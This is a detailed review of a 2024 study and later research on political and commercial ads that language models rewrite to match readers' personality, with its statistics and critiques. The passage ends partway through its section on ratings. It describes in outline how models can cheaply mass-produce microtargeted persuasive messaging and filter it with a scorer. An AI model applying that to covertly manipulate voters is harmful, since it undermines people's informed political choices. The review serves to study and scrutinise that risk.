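# AI-written political ads matched to a reader's openness to experience: the 2024 study and the evidence since

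## How the study was designed and how its ads were written

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that people rate political ads as slightly more persuasive when the wording suits their openness to experience. This personality trait describes how much someone seeks out new experiences and ideas over familiar ones. They also found that ChatGPT, a large language model (an AI system that generates text), could automatically tailor an ad's wording in this way.

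Advertisers have always sorted their audiences, which is why few cosmetics ads run in motorcycle magazines. In microtargeting, the advertiser goes further and chooses or writes a message to suit the known or inferred traits of one person or a small group. People worry most about the inference of traits. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported in 2015 that a computer model given 300 of a person's Facebook likes could assess their personality more accurately than a spouse could.

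Matching political messages to personality became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed in 2016 that it could sway voters by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The company had data on about 30 million American voters from the academic Aleksandr Kogan, who modelled people's personalities using a Facebook quiz app and the Facebook likes of quiz-takers and their friends. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, later examined the company's files and found less than the company had advertised. In its closing letter to Parliament, ICO (2020) described mostly off-the-shelf methods, predictions that were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and staff who doubted the company's public claims. It also found no involvement in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond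 early enquiries and some analysis of UKIP membership data. This contradicts Simchon and colleagues, who write that the company was involved in the Vote Leave campaign. The scandal did not settle whether matching a message to a personality has any effect, and experiments before 2024 had conflicting results.

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The 2024 study dealt only with openness, which the researchers measured with the 12 openness items of the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard questionnaire. The Colby Personality Lab's page *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* lists the trait as Open-Mindedness. Respondents rate how far they agree with short descriptions of themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2* has the full list, which includes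 being "curious about many different things". Half of the openness items describe low openness, such as having few artistic interests, so agreeing with them lowers the score.

A campaign that wanted ten versions of an ad used to need somebody to write all ten, and then had to test whether each one appealed to its intended readers. A language model can write them cheaply, in seconds, from a single template. The researchers had already built their own tool for the testing.

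### The openness scorer

The openness scorer is a machine-learning model that estimates from an ad's text how open to experience its likely readers are. In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) built it from Reddit data in two stages.

About 1,100 people who comment on four fiction-writing forums filled in the personality questionnaire and let the researchers collect their comments, about 695,000 in all. The researchers then trained a version of BERT, an older language model that turns text into numbers, to predict each person's traits from their comments. For users outside the training data, its openness predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at r = 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

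The first model predicts openness from what people write, but ads are text that people read, so the researchers trained a second model, the openness scorer. They ran the first model over the comments of another 10,050 Reddit users to predict each user's openness score. They then paired each user with one story the user had commented on favourably, and trained the openness scorer to predict the user's score from the story's text alone. All the scores it was trained on were therefore the first model's predictions rather than questionnaire results.

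The scorer's accuracy is low. In cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest), its openness estimates correlated at 0.15 with the first model's predictions. For 939 users with real questionnaire scores, the correlation was 0.10. Squaring these figures shows that the text accounts for about 2% and 1% of the differences in readers' openness. In their 2025 slides, *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues defend correlations of this size by comparing them with the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose (r = 0.11), which is negligible in any single case but not across a population. That is a reasonable defence of a small effect on millions of people, but a weaker one of a measuring instrument that the researchers apply to ten ads.

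Still, the low correlation doesn't make the scorer useless. People pick stories for many reasons, so even a perfect estimate of a story's average reader would predict any one reader badly. Whether the scorer ranks ads sensibly matters more for the ad study, and the 2023 team had some direct evidence on this. They scored more than 1,500 political ads from Facebook, took 20 from the top tenth and 20 from the bottom tenth, and asked 50 people in the UK how open each one seemed. The raters judged the high-scoring ads to be clearly more open. This supports the scorer at the extremes, but the team didn't test ads in the middle.

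The scores are based on word patterns that mostly reflect style, such as the use of pronouns and function words, and have little to do with topic. This matters when a language model rewrites ads, because a rewrite can change much more than style.

### Ads, participants and ratings

The 2024 study drew on the same pool of 1,552 political ads, which ran on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021. Facebook classes public health messages as political, along with ads for parties and candidates, as the researchers explain in Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*. The pool evidently held a fair number of these messages, since Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) left out official Covid-19 recommendations when they used the same ads in one experiment of a follow-up study, *Warning people that they are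 being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

All four studies followed one routine. The participants were UK residents on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research: 440 in study 1a and about 800 in each of the others, with an average age of around 40. Each person saw ten ads in the format of a Facebook ad and rated every one on six statements, from 1 to 5. The 12 openness questions came at the end. The whole thing took about six minutes, which works out at five seconds per answer with the reading included, so these are quick impressions. (People don't linger over ads on Facebook either.)

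The researchers adapted the six statements from a 2012 experiment by Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen, which the Association for Psychological Science described in *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*. That experiment had 324 participants and used five mobile phone ads, one for each of the Big Five traits. Carrella and colleagues give two examples of this kind of statement, "Overall, I like this ad" and one about being willing to click on the link. Together the statements measure perceived persuasiveness, or how persuasive people say a message is, which may or may not track real changes of mind.

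The researchers measured openness after participants had rated the ads, so they could not target participants in the ordinary sense by picking ads to suit them. Some participants happened to see ads that fitted them, and the researchers worked out the fit afterwards. This order also prevented the personality questions from tipping participants off before they rated the ads.

Studies 1a and 1b used real ads written by people. The researchers used the openness scores to pick ten ads from the pool, and every participant rated the same ten. Study 1b repeated 1a with a larger sample. The weakness of this design is that the ads differ in many ways, so if open people prefer one ad to another, they may be responding to its cause rather than its wording.

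Studies 2a and 2b largely deal with that problem. Each of the ten ads was rewritten in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and participants were shown one or the other at random. Because both versions start from the same ad, a difference in their ratings must come from the rewriting. But participants in these two studies did not rate the original ads, so the results can show whether a matched message beats a mismatched one, but not whether it beats the generic ad that a campaign would otherwise have run.

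### How the language models rewrote the ads

GPT-3 wrote the ad versions for study 2a, and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo from February 2023) wrote those for study 2b. Newer models replaced both long ago.

The prompt contained a short definition of openness to experience, then a request to rephrase the ad to appeal to people at one end of the trait, and then the ad itself. The definition described people high in openness as drawn to new experiences and self-examination, and people low in it as more comfortable with what is familiar and traditional. The researchers generated one output for each version rather than picking the best of several, arguing that random variation between outputs would matter little to a campaign working at scale.

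The researchers gave ChatGPT one instruction that they did not give GPT-3, which was to make the ad a little more persuasive to the group in question without overselling. Any difference between studies 2a and 2b could therefore come from the better model, the extra instruction or both. The researchers attributed it to the more powerful model.

One of the ads was about access to vaccines, and the researchers printed it in Scientific American together with its two rewrites:

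- The original, from the time when Boris Johnson was prime minister: "Vaccines should be available to everyone, everywhere. Tell Boris Johnson to take action."
- The high-openness version: "Experience the extraordinary and join the global movement for universal access to vaccines!" The reader should then sign up, so that people all over the world can benefit.
- The low-openness version: "Protect yourself and your family. Get your vaccines and stay safe." After that comes a recommendation of "the traditional approach" and, as in the original, a call to press Johnson for action.

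The tone changes, as intended, but so does the content. The original demands that the government help other people get vaccines. The low-openness version mostly advises readers to get vaccinated themselves for their family's sake, and makes the political demand only at the end. The high-openness version keeps the global cause but doesn't mention the prime minister. Someone who prefers one version may therefore be responding to its argument or its request rather than to a style that fits their personality. This hardly matters to a campaign, which can use any version that works, but it matters a lot for the claim that matching the style to the trait makes the ad persuasive, and the researchers do describe their effect as one of style.

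ChatGPT complied with these requests. Simchon and colleagues noted that rephrasing text for a particular audience broke none of OpenAI's usage rules, so the company had built no safeguard against it. OpenAI's policy at the time did forbid developers to build custom applications for campaign work on its models, as Bernard (2024) pointed out in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, but open models had no such restriction.

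Before showing the rewrites to anyone, the researchers ran them through the openness scorer to check whether the high-openness versions scored higher. The GPT-3 versions barely did, with d = 0.07 (the average difference divided by the spread of the differences) and a 95% confidence interval that started at zero. For ChatGPT, d was 0.51. The reported statistics fit a comparison within pairs, across roughly 870 pairs for GPT-3 and 1,000 for ChatGPT. If the differences follow a bell curve, the high-openness version scored higher in about 53 of every 100 GPT-3 pairs and about 70 of every 100 ChatGPT pairs.

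From each model's output, the researchers kept only the ten pairs of ads whose two versions had the widest gap in score. The ratings therefore describe the best of a large batch, as measured by the scorer, rather than either model's average output. This selection is less unfair than it may sound, because a campaign could apply the same filter at almost no cost. But the GPT-3 ads in study 2a still make GPT-3 look better than its average output would.

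The researchers also had human raters assess a smaller sample of the rewrites. Because OpenAI's models are closed to outside inspection, they repeated the algorithmic validation with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and came to similar conclusions.

### The mismatch score

To test whether fit matters, the researchers needed a number for how badly a given ad fits a given person. They used

mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

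The z stands for standardising, which means subtracting the average from a score and dividing the result by the standard deviation. This gives the score's distance from the average in standard deviations. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so only the size of the gap counts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that participants average 3.6 on the openness questionnaire with a standard deviation of 0.6. The high-openness version of an ad has a z of 1.5 and the low-openness version has a z of −1. Someone who scores 4.2 has a z of (4.2 − 3.6) / 0.6 = 1, so their mismatch is |1 − 1.5| = 0.5 with the high-openness version and |1 − (−1)| = 2 with the low-openness version. Someone who scores 3.0 has a z of −1, so their mismatch is 2.5 with the high-openness version and 0, a perfect fit, with the low-openness version.

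The authors call this the "matching score", which is confusing because a higher value means a worse match. If matching works, ratings should fall as the score rises, so the coefficient should be negative.

The formula also treats the person's and the ad's z-scores as if they were on the same scale. The person's score comes from a questionnaire and is relative to other people, while the ad's comes from the openness scorer and is relative to other ads. An ad one standard deviation above the average ad may therefore not be the ideal ad for a person one standard deviation above the average person. The formula still seems reasonable as a rough ranking of better and worse fits.

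The researchers' statistical model predicts ratings from the mismatch score, the person's openness and the ad's openness. Including the two openness scores as separate terms guards against the simpler explanations that open people rate everything higher or that ads with high openness scores are better ads. The model also accounts for some participants rating more generously than others and some ads being more popular than others.

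The mismatch score was not part of the original plan. In their preregistration, a public record of the analysis they intended to run, the researchers had sorted ads into just two classes, high and low. They switched to the continuous score because it made the model simpler, and they report that the planned analyses broadly agree with the new one. (Their statement on this lists study 2b both as preregistered and as not preregistered. One of the two mentions is presumably a slip for 1b.)

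## What the ratings showed and how large the effect is

In all four studies, people gave lower ratings to ads that matched them less well. The drop was clear for human-written ads, small for ChatGPT's ads, and too small to distinguish from chance for GPT-3's.

| Study | Who wrote the ads | Change in rating per unit of mismatch | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | People | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 | below 0.001 |
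| 1b | People | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 | below 0.001 |
| 2a | GPT-3 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.0003 | 0.057 |
| 2b | ChatGPT | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 | below 0.001 |

One unit of mismatch is a gap of one standard deviation between the person's openness and the ad's. The −0.03 for ChatGPT means that an ad with one more unit of mismatch gets a rating 0.03 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if mismatch made no difference, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

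The coefficients come from a linear mixed model, which describes each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + a × person's openness + c × ad's openness + b × mismatch + person's offset + ad's offset + noise

The table gives b. The two offsets, which statisticians call random intercepts, allow for generous raters and popular ads.

The largest effects came from ads that people wrote and AI only scored for openness. Simchon and colleagues report "consistent efficacy across four studies". The direction of the effect was consistent, but only one of the two language-model studies reached statistical significance.

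It isn't clear that ChatGPT did better than GPT-3. Their coefficients differ by roughly 1.7 standard errors, based on the reported figures, which is short of the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance (rounding makes this imprecise). If the difference is real, the extra instruction in ChatGPT's prompt may have caused it.

### The effect in rating points

How much a campaign would gain by matching depends on how badly an ad fits its reader to begin with. If people's and ads' scores are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, the median gap between them is about 0.95 units. Closing that gap completely would raise ratings by about 0.03 points for the ChatGPT ads (0.95 × 0.03), about 0.08 points for study 1b, and about 0.01 points for GPT-3.

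People can only answer in whole points, so a gain of 0.03 means about one answer in 35 goes up by one point. In study 1b, it would be about one in 13.

The researchers picked ads with extreme scores, so a bell curve may not describe them well. This matters little, because the median gap would only rise from 0.95 to 1.05 if half the ads scored one standard deviation above the average and the other half scored one standard deviation below it.

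The bigger problem is that no campaign could match its ads perfectly to every reader. If a campaign had two ChatGPT versions of an ad, one a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below it, and knew everyone's openness exactly, sending each person the better version rather than a random one would raise the average rating by about 0.02 points. If it had to estimate openness from people's online comments, with the 0.39 correlation that the researchers' earlier model achieved, the gain would fall to less than 0.01 points. These are rough calculations from the published coefficients, not results from the paper, and they assume the effect is the same for everyone.

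For comparison, the researchers cite a review of 702 experimental tests in which matching a message to its audience's motivations had an average effect of r = 0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation. In the 2025 follow-up by the same group, which used the same kind of rating scale, answers had a standard deviation of 1.26 points. On that basis, closing the median gap raises ratings by about 0.02 standard deviations for the ChatGPT ads and 0.06 for study 1b. Single answers are noisier than averages over several questions, which makes these two figures somewhat too small, but that can't account for most of the difference from the review's average.

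In that follow-up, Carrella and colleagues treated effects smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.126 points, as too small to matter. This threshold was their software's default, and they used it to dismiss a statistically significant effect of warning labels. The typical gain from matching is also negligible by this standard, even for the human-written ads. The default is arbitrary, but it is hard to see why it should apply to the warnings and not to the matching.

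### The simulation of 100,000 people

The paper's most striking numbers come from a simulation of 100,000 responses, which used 3, the middle of the rating scale, as the cutoff for persuasion. The researchers found that 2,490 more people per 100,000 would be "persuaded due to the style" with a perfect match than with the median mismatch. Comparing the best match with the worst raised the number to 11,405.

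"Persuaded" is a strong word for what the simulation measures. It counts people as persuaded if their rating crosses the midpoint, so a move from 2.98 to 3.01 counts but a much larger move from 1.5 to 2.9 does not. It involves no votes or political opinions. If ratings average about 2.7 with a standard deviation of 1.26, as in the follow-up, around 40,000 of the 100,000 would count as persuaded before any matching.

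The researchers don't state in the main text which study's coefficient they used, but it is possible to work backwards. Take the same average and standard deviation, assume a bell curve, and close the median gap of 0.95 units. The number of extra people above the midpoint is then about:

- 2,400 per 100,000 with study 1b's coefficient of −0.08
- 2,100 with study 1a's −0.07
- 900 with ChatGPT's −0.03
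- 300 with GPT-3's −0.01

The published figure of 2,490 is close to the first of these. This reconstruction is approximate and assumes the coefficients are in raw rating points, as the notation suggests. Still, ChatGPT's coefficient could hardly produce the published figure. The standard deviation would have to be under half a point even if the average rating were at the midpoint, where a small shift moves the most people across.

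The headline figure very probably comes from real Facebook ads that people wrote, although the paper's title is about generative AI. The corresponding figure for the ChatGPT ads is a little over a third as large.

### Do small effects add up?

Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that their effects are "rather small". They argue that small effects become substantial at scale, that automation makes the scale possible, and that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections. Bernard makes the same argument about American swing states, where a few thousand votes can decide the presidency. He adds that nobody knows whether the advantage would last once voters got used to such ads.

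The studies give no estimate of how many votes matching ads to readers would change, so the effect on elections is unknown. A change of one vote in a thousand would decide some elections. Rival campaigns can also use the same models, which would cancel out some of the gains.

In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford reanalyzed the study's data to compare the effect of matching with everything else that affected the ratings. The differences between people were huge, and the differences between ads, though smaller, were still far larger than the effect of matching. He concludes that a campaign should worry much more about finding an ad that works on everyone than about fine-tuning it for different groups.

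The comparison between ads is the more useful of Stafford's two, because a campaign can replace a bad ad with a better one but can't change how highly some people rate all ads. To get this larger gain, the campaign has to test its ads to find out which are better. Stafford cites work by the political scientist David Broockman and colleagues, in which political professionals were no better than the general public at predicting which messages would persuade people, and didn't agree with each other either.

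There are two replies to Stafford. The ads in the study promote different causes, so some of the variation between them isn't available to a campaign with only one cause to promote. A campaign can also find its best ad and then have a language model write two versions of it, matched to readers' openness, at almost no cost. The matching effect may therefore be small and still worth having. That is a much weaker claim than the paper's "manipulation machine", the phrase Stafford mostly doubts.

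These results assume that ratings of persuasiveness reflect actual persuasion. The researchers defend the ratings with a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at r = 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. They also argue that clicks, the obvious alternative, are better suited to studying shopping than political ideas. But a correlation between people can arise because those who already agree with a message both rate it highly and hold the attitude it promotes. Carrella and colleagues describe another objection from critics, that the correlation doesn't show that better-rated messages change more minds. In response, they cite a longitudinal experiment in which the vaping-prevention ads that people rated as more effective left them less susceptible to vaping later on.

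In *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay side with the critics. Citing this study as their example, they write that studies of perceived persuasiveness find much larger effects than studies that measure attitudes after people see a message. That may be true of rating studies in general, but this one is a poor example because its effect was only 0.02 standard deviations. If ratings do exaggerate, the real effect of the ChatGPT ads would be even smaller.

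### What the design can't separate

The larger coefficients in studies 1a and 1b may partly reflect which causes open people care about. The effect is much smaller for the paired rewrites, which could mean that most of the original effect came from topic. The scoring could also explain the drop, because the mismatch score measures an ad's openness relative to other ads. If the researchers standardised the scores within each study, and the real ads covered a wider range of openness than the rewrites, one unit of mismatch would represent a bigger difference in wording in study 1b than in study 2b, and the coefficients would not be strictly comparable.

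Studies 2a and 2b have no ratings for the original ads, so they can't show whether matching made an ad more persuasive or mismatching made it less so. If an original would have scored 2.70, the ChatGPT result would look the same whether the matched and mismatched versions scored 2.74 and 2.70 or 2.70 and 2.66. In the second case matching adds nothing, and a campaign would learn only not to send people the wrong version. The abstract states that personalised ads beat "nonpersonalized ads" in studies 1a and 1b, but those studies compared ads that happened to fit a person well with ads that happened to fit badly. In Scientific American the researchers describe the rewrites more accurately, as matched versions that beat mismatched ones. Experiments that include a generic message are less encouraging for microtargeting. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of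 political microtargeting with large language models*, found no statistically significant advantage for GPT-4's targeted messages over its untargeted ones.

The number of ads is also a limitation. About 800 people took part in study 2b, but they rated versions of only ten ads, which the researchers had chosen because the two versions differed so much. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper about brain-scanning experiments, points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison between five people in one condition and five in another, yet many do the equivalent with the pictures or texts they show participants. More participants would make the result for these ten ads more precise, but they wouldn't show that it holds for other ads.

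### How far to trust the p-values

The degrees of freedom for study 1b show that each row of data is one person's answer to one statement. The 803 people each responded to six statements about each of ten ads, giving 48,180 answers. Subtracting the seven quantities that the model estimates leaves 48,173 degrees of freedom.

The model treats a person's six answers about an ad as more independent than they are, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All six answers share one mismatch score, and they also resemble each other because someone who likes an ad will probably agree with most of the statements. The model has an offset for each person and for each ad, but none for a particular person's reaction to a particular ad.

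A rough correction uses the t-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error and must be beyond about 2 to be significant. In the worst case, the six answers are pure repetition and the t-value shrinks by a factor of √6, or 2.45. Study 1b's would then fall from 12.9 to 5.3 and study 1a's from 7.4 to 3.0, so both would remain significant. ChatGPT's would fall from 4.25 to 1.7, which is not significant. The correct values lie between the original and worst-case figures. If the leftover correlation among the six answers were 0.5, ChatGPT's t-value would be about 2.3, which is significant but far from p < 0.001.

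The model also has no random slopes, so it assumes mismatch matters equally for every person and every ad. Suppose one of the ten ads appeals to open people for a reason specific to that ad. The model may count this as evidence for matching, once for each of the hundreds of people who saw the ad, whereas random slopes would allow it to treat the appeal as particular to that ad. In *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, Barr (2013) recommends random slopes for whatever varies within a person or within an item when people give repeated ratings. Here, they would allow people to differ in how they respond to an ad's openness, and ads to differ in how much they appeal to open readers.

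Without refitting the model, it is hard to say how much difference this would make. Heisig and Schaeffer (2019) examined 30 comparable interactions in survey data from 28 countries, and adding a random slope cut the t-value by at least 31% in three quarters of them. A 31% cut would reduce ChatGPT's t-value to 2.9 if nothing else changed. Accounting for the repetition among the six answers as well could easily bring it below 2.

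Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated an experiment with 50 people and 20 items and showed that the fullest possible model can miss real effects. They recommend keeping only the slopes that the data support. This would be a good defence of the simpler model if the ad researchers had tested for slopes and found none worth including, but they mention no such test in the main text. They added random slopes in the 2025 follow-up, where the standard errors for targeting were several times larger, although the design was also different.

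The departure from the preregistered plan is less worrying, since the researchers report similar results from the planned analyses and kept the original hypotheses and target sample sizes. The confusion over which studies they preregistered matters because it concerns study 2b, the only one in which a language model's ads produced a significant result. In their 2025 slides, Lewandowsky and colleagues describe all four studies as preregistered, but according to the paper, 2b was not. If the paper is correct, the main evidence for automated matching comes from a study with no public record of what the researchers planned to test.

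## Later studies that asked people to rate or choose matched messages

In January 2025 the same group published a follow-up that repeated the half of the 2024 work that used human-written ads. Simchon and colleagues had suggested software that alerts people when an ad fits their personality suspiciously well. In the follow-up, Carrella and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether such an alert removes a matched ad's advantage.

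### The follow-up with warnings

In each of three studies, people rated 15 real Facebook ads, ten that suited their openness and five that did not. A popup covered five of the ten matched ads, picked at random for each person, until the person closed it. In the second and third studies, the popup began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you," and gave psychological microtargeting as the likely reason. The researchers knew each person's openness in advance, so they could choose ads to suit it, which the 2024 design did not allow.

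The average ratings, on the usual scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Study | People | Matched ads | Matched ads with a warning | Non-targeted ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.68 | 2.66 | 2.47 |
| Second | 432 | 2.74 | 2.71 | 2.59 |
| Third | 669 | 2.84 | 2.76 | 2.65 |

Matched ads scored 0.15 to 0.21 points higher every time. The differences were statistically significant even with random slopes, which the 2024 analysis lacked. But two of the three p-values were only a little below 0.05 (0.035 and 0.033).

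The "non-targeted" ads were apparently suited to the other end of the trait, not generic, since the researchers describe their core manipulation as match against mismatch. If so, the follow-up, like the 2024 studies, can't show whether a matched ad beats an ordinary one.

The advantage looks much bigger than the few hundredths of a point in 2024, mainly because the researchers invited only people in the top and bottom 30% for openness. If openness follows a bell curve, those people are on average about 1.16 standard deviations from the middle. If the ads were one standard deviation out on either side, the mismatched ads would be about 1.8 standard deviations further from their readers than the matched ones. With Study 1b's coefficient of −0.08, the expected difference would be 0.14 points, close to what the follow-up found, while ChatGPT's −0.03 would give 0.05. The result therefore agrees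 with the earlier one for human-written ads, but the follow-up didn't test the 40% of people in the middle.

People in two of the three samples had taken part in the group's earlier ad surveys. The third sample was new and gave much the same result, so familiarity with the research probably doesn't explain the effect. The bigger limitation is that no language model wrote any of the ads, so open people may simply have preferred some of the causes, as in studies 1a and 1b.

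The mismatch score, the central measure in the 2024 study, did not predict ratings consistently in the follow-up. Among matched ads, a higher score predicted significantly lower ratings only in the second study (−0.16 per unit, p = 0.045). In the first study, ratings of matched ads rose slightly with the score, which mattered only for non-targeted ads. In the third, ratings fell as the score rose, but not significantly. An effect may have been hard to detect because people and ads both came from the extremes, so scores can't have varied much within each group of ads. Still, the follow-up confirms only that good fits beat bad ones, not that ratings fall steadily as the fit gets worse.

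The warnings did very little. Only the third study found a statistically significant drop (p = 0.046), and the researchers used an equivalence test to argue that even this one was too small to matter. The test checks whether an effect's whole confidence interval falls within a range considered negligible, here 0.126 points either side of zero. The 90% intervals for the popup were −0.085 to 0.033, −0.094 to 0.027 and −0.115 to −0.011, so all three effects were negligible by this standard.

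That standard favors the conclusion because the advantage that the popup was supposed to remove was small. A drop of 0.12 points would count as negligible, yet it would be about four fifths of the matched ads' advantage in the second study. In the third study, the popup removed more than a third of the advantage. The confidence intervals for targeting also extend into the negligible range in all three studies, and come within 0.02 points of zero in two of them. The paper's title is accurate in saying that warnings fail to *eliminate* the advantage, but whether they reduce it by a useful fraction is still an open question.

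Carrella and colleagues suggest why the popup might have failed. People may have taken it as confirmation that the ad was right for them. They also knew that the targeting used their own answers to earlier surveys, which people tend to mind less than covert tracking. And a warning could stop someone from clicking on or sharing an ad without lowering their rating of it, but these studies did not test that.

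### Matched messages written by language models

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) is the main parallel to the 2024 study's ChatGPT result. It covers four studies, divided into seven sub-studies, with 1,788 people in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote the messages from prompts of a sentence or so that named or described the trait.

In the early studies, participants saw two ads side by side, one for each end of a trait, and marked on an 11-point scale which one they found more effective. Later participants rated one ad at a time and gave the amount they would be willing to pay for the product. The results for openness were:

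| Product | People | Measure | Effect of openness (β) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 120 | Preference between two ads | 0.36 | below 0.001 |
| iPhone | 471 | Preference between two ads | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| Nike trainers | 192 | Preference between two ads | 0.19 | 0.012 |
| iPhone | 192 | Rating of a single ad | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| iPhone | the same 192 | Willingness to pay | 0.15 | 0.085 |

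A β of 0.16 means that people one standard deviation higher in openness leaned towards the high-openness ad by 0.16 standard deviations more. These effects are several times larger than any in the 2024 political study, but the results are hard to compare. Showing opposite ads side by side draws attention to the feature that differs and cancels out how much a person likes iPhones or ads in general. People scrolling through Facebook don't see the two versions together. A phone ad written from scratch for adventurous people can also differ from its opposite far more than two rewrites of the same vaccine appeal differ from each other.

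Matching messages to people's extraversion worked at least as well as matching them to openness, but matching them to agreeableness never worked. Matching to conscientiousness had an effect for iPhones but not for trainers. Messages encouraging exercise did not do significantly better when they matched people's tendency to pursue gains or avoid losses. The researchers matched speeches on climate policy to moral values instead of personality. Appeals to loyalty, fairness and authority did better with people who held those values, but appeals to care and purity did not. In all, 20 of the 33 effects they tested were significant and 30 went in the expected direction.

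Matching had weaker effects on the hypothetical amounts people were willing to pay or donate. In one test, 320 people each saw only one version of an iPhone ad and one version of a climate speech. They rated the matched versions as more effective, but the amounts they offered were not significantly higher.

One study did compare matched ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for trainers, based on whichever of three traits was most extreme in that person. The participants compared these with ads generated from a prompt that mentioned no trait. The personalised Rome ad scored 0.24 points higher on a 7-point scale, or 0.16 standard deviations. The gain for trainers was half that and not significant. So matched ads can do better than generic ones, at least for holidays, where there is plenty to tailor. But none of the studies in this section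 matched a political message to a Big Five trait, so none directly replicates the 2024 result for political ads written by ChatGPT.

The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and told others that an AI had both written the ads and tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure detectably changed the matching effect. This fits the popup result, although 471 people split into three groups may well be too few to detect a moderate change.

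*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads written by language models with ads written by people. It came out in December 2025, but its personality experiment used GPT-3.5 and had already appeared in a short 2024 paper. Each of the 400 participants rated one of four one-line ads for a fictional phone. Two ads were aimed at people high in openness and two at people high in neuroticism. In each pair, a person wrote one ad and the model wrote the other. Participants then saw all four and picked their favourite.

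The model's ads received 51.1% of the choices and the human ads 48.9%. These figures don't show whether matching works, because they combine everyone's choices regardless of personality and there was no generic ad to choose. The split by trait was less even. The two openness ads together received 58% of the choices, though they may just be better phone ads.

The ratings are more direct evidence on matching. Readers whose openness matched the model's openness ad gave it 4.14 out of 5 for liking, compared with 3.71 from other readers, and the gaps for wanting to buy the phone or find out more were similar or larger. Matched readers rated the neuroticism ad lower than other readers did, though not significantly. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people become more cautious when an ad plays on their anxieties. But both comparisons are between different people reading the same ad,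 so the openness result could also arise if open people rate all phone ads higher. Simchon and colleagues' model accounts for this possibility with a separate term. Each type of ad was also represented by a single sentence, so the openness result only weakly supports matching.

Their second experiment tested ads that newer models wrote around general persuasion techniques, such as expert endorsement, instead of matching them to personality. The ads also had AI-generated images. The 800 participants preferred these ads to human-made ones by 59.1% to 40.9%. This gain came from making one ad better for everyone, as Stafford recommends.

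Targeting looks less promising when tailored political messages are compared with generic ones. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, Behl and Zarbock (2025) had GPT-4o argue against the existing views of 271 German speakers on four issues, including nuclear power and a motorway speed limit. Some participants got arguments tailored to their political profile, some got arguments tailored to the opposite profile, and the rest got generic ones. The three kinds got almost identical scores for quality (4.68, 4.66 and 4.69). Agreement with the position argued for, on a scale from 1 to 9, was highest after the generic arguments (3.22), followed by the tailored (3.05) and wrongly tailored ones (2.95).

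Only the gap between generic and wrongly tailored arguments was significant (p = 0.025). The paper's p-values look one-sided, which would make the usual two-sided figure about 0.05. If the pattern is real, wrong targeting makes a message less persuasive but right targeting doesn't improve it, which is one of the two possibilities the 2024 design could not tell apart. The profiles were political, though, so personality might work differently. *AI meets politics* (2026) examines targeting AI-written messages by personality, age and political orientation in 15 countries.

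### Questionnaire scores and inferred personality

Nearly all these experiments measured personality with a questionnaire. A campaign would have to infer it from people's online behaviour, and the one direct comparison suggests that a lot is lost in doing so. In *Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting*, Zarouali, Dobber and Schreuder (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 280 people. They studied a different trait, whether someone leans towards thinking or feeling in the Myers-Briggs personality typology. Participants saw a rational or an emotional political ad, then reported their attitude to the party and whether they intended to vote for it.

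Matched ads did better when the researchers used questionnaire scores, apparently because people found them more relevant. The effect was not significant when they used scores from a machine-learning model. In their 2021 project description, Zarouali and Dobber explain that this approach uses an algorithm to predict personality from people's Twitter posts, with the questionnaire as the gold standard for checking it.

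Inferred personality may still be useful, because errors in the scores make any real effect look smaller. The 2023 Reddit model's predictions correlated at 0.39 with questionnaire scores, so a matching effect measured with a predictor of that quality would appear at roughly 39% of its true size. An experiment would then need six to seven times as many people to detect it, or about 1,800 instead of 280. An earlier experiment led by Zarouali also used a personality-profiling algorithm and found that matched political ads were more persuasive, so the evidence is mixed.

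For a campaign, however, dilution is a real loss, because the campaign will send many people the version meant for somebody else, and more participants or a bigger audience won't fix that.

### Whether ratings track persuasion

Most of these results are ratings, so they are evidence of persuasion only to the extent that ratings predict persuasion, which is disputed. Simchon and colleagues rely on a correlation of 0.41 between the two, but it compares people rather than messages.

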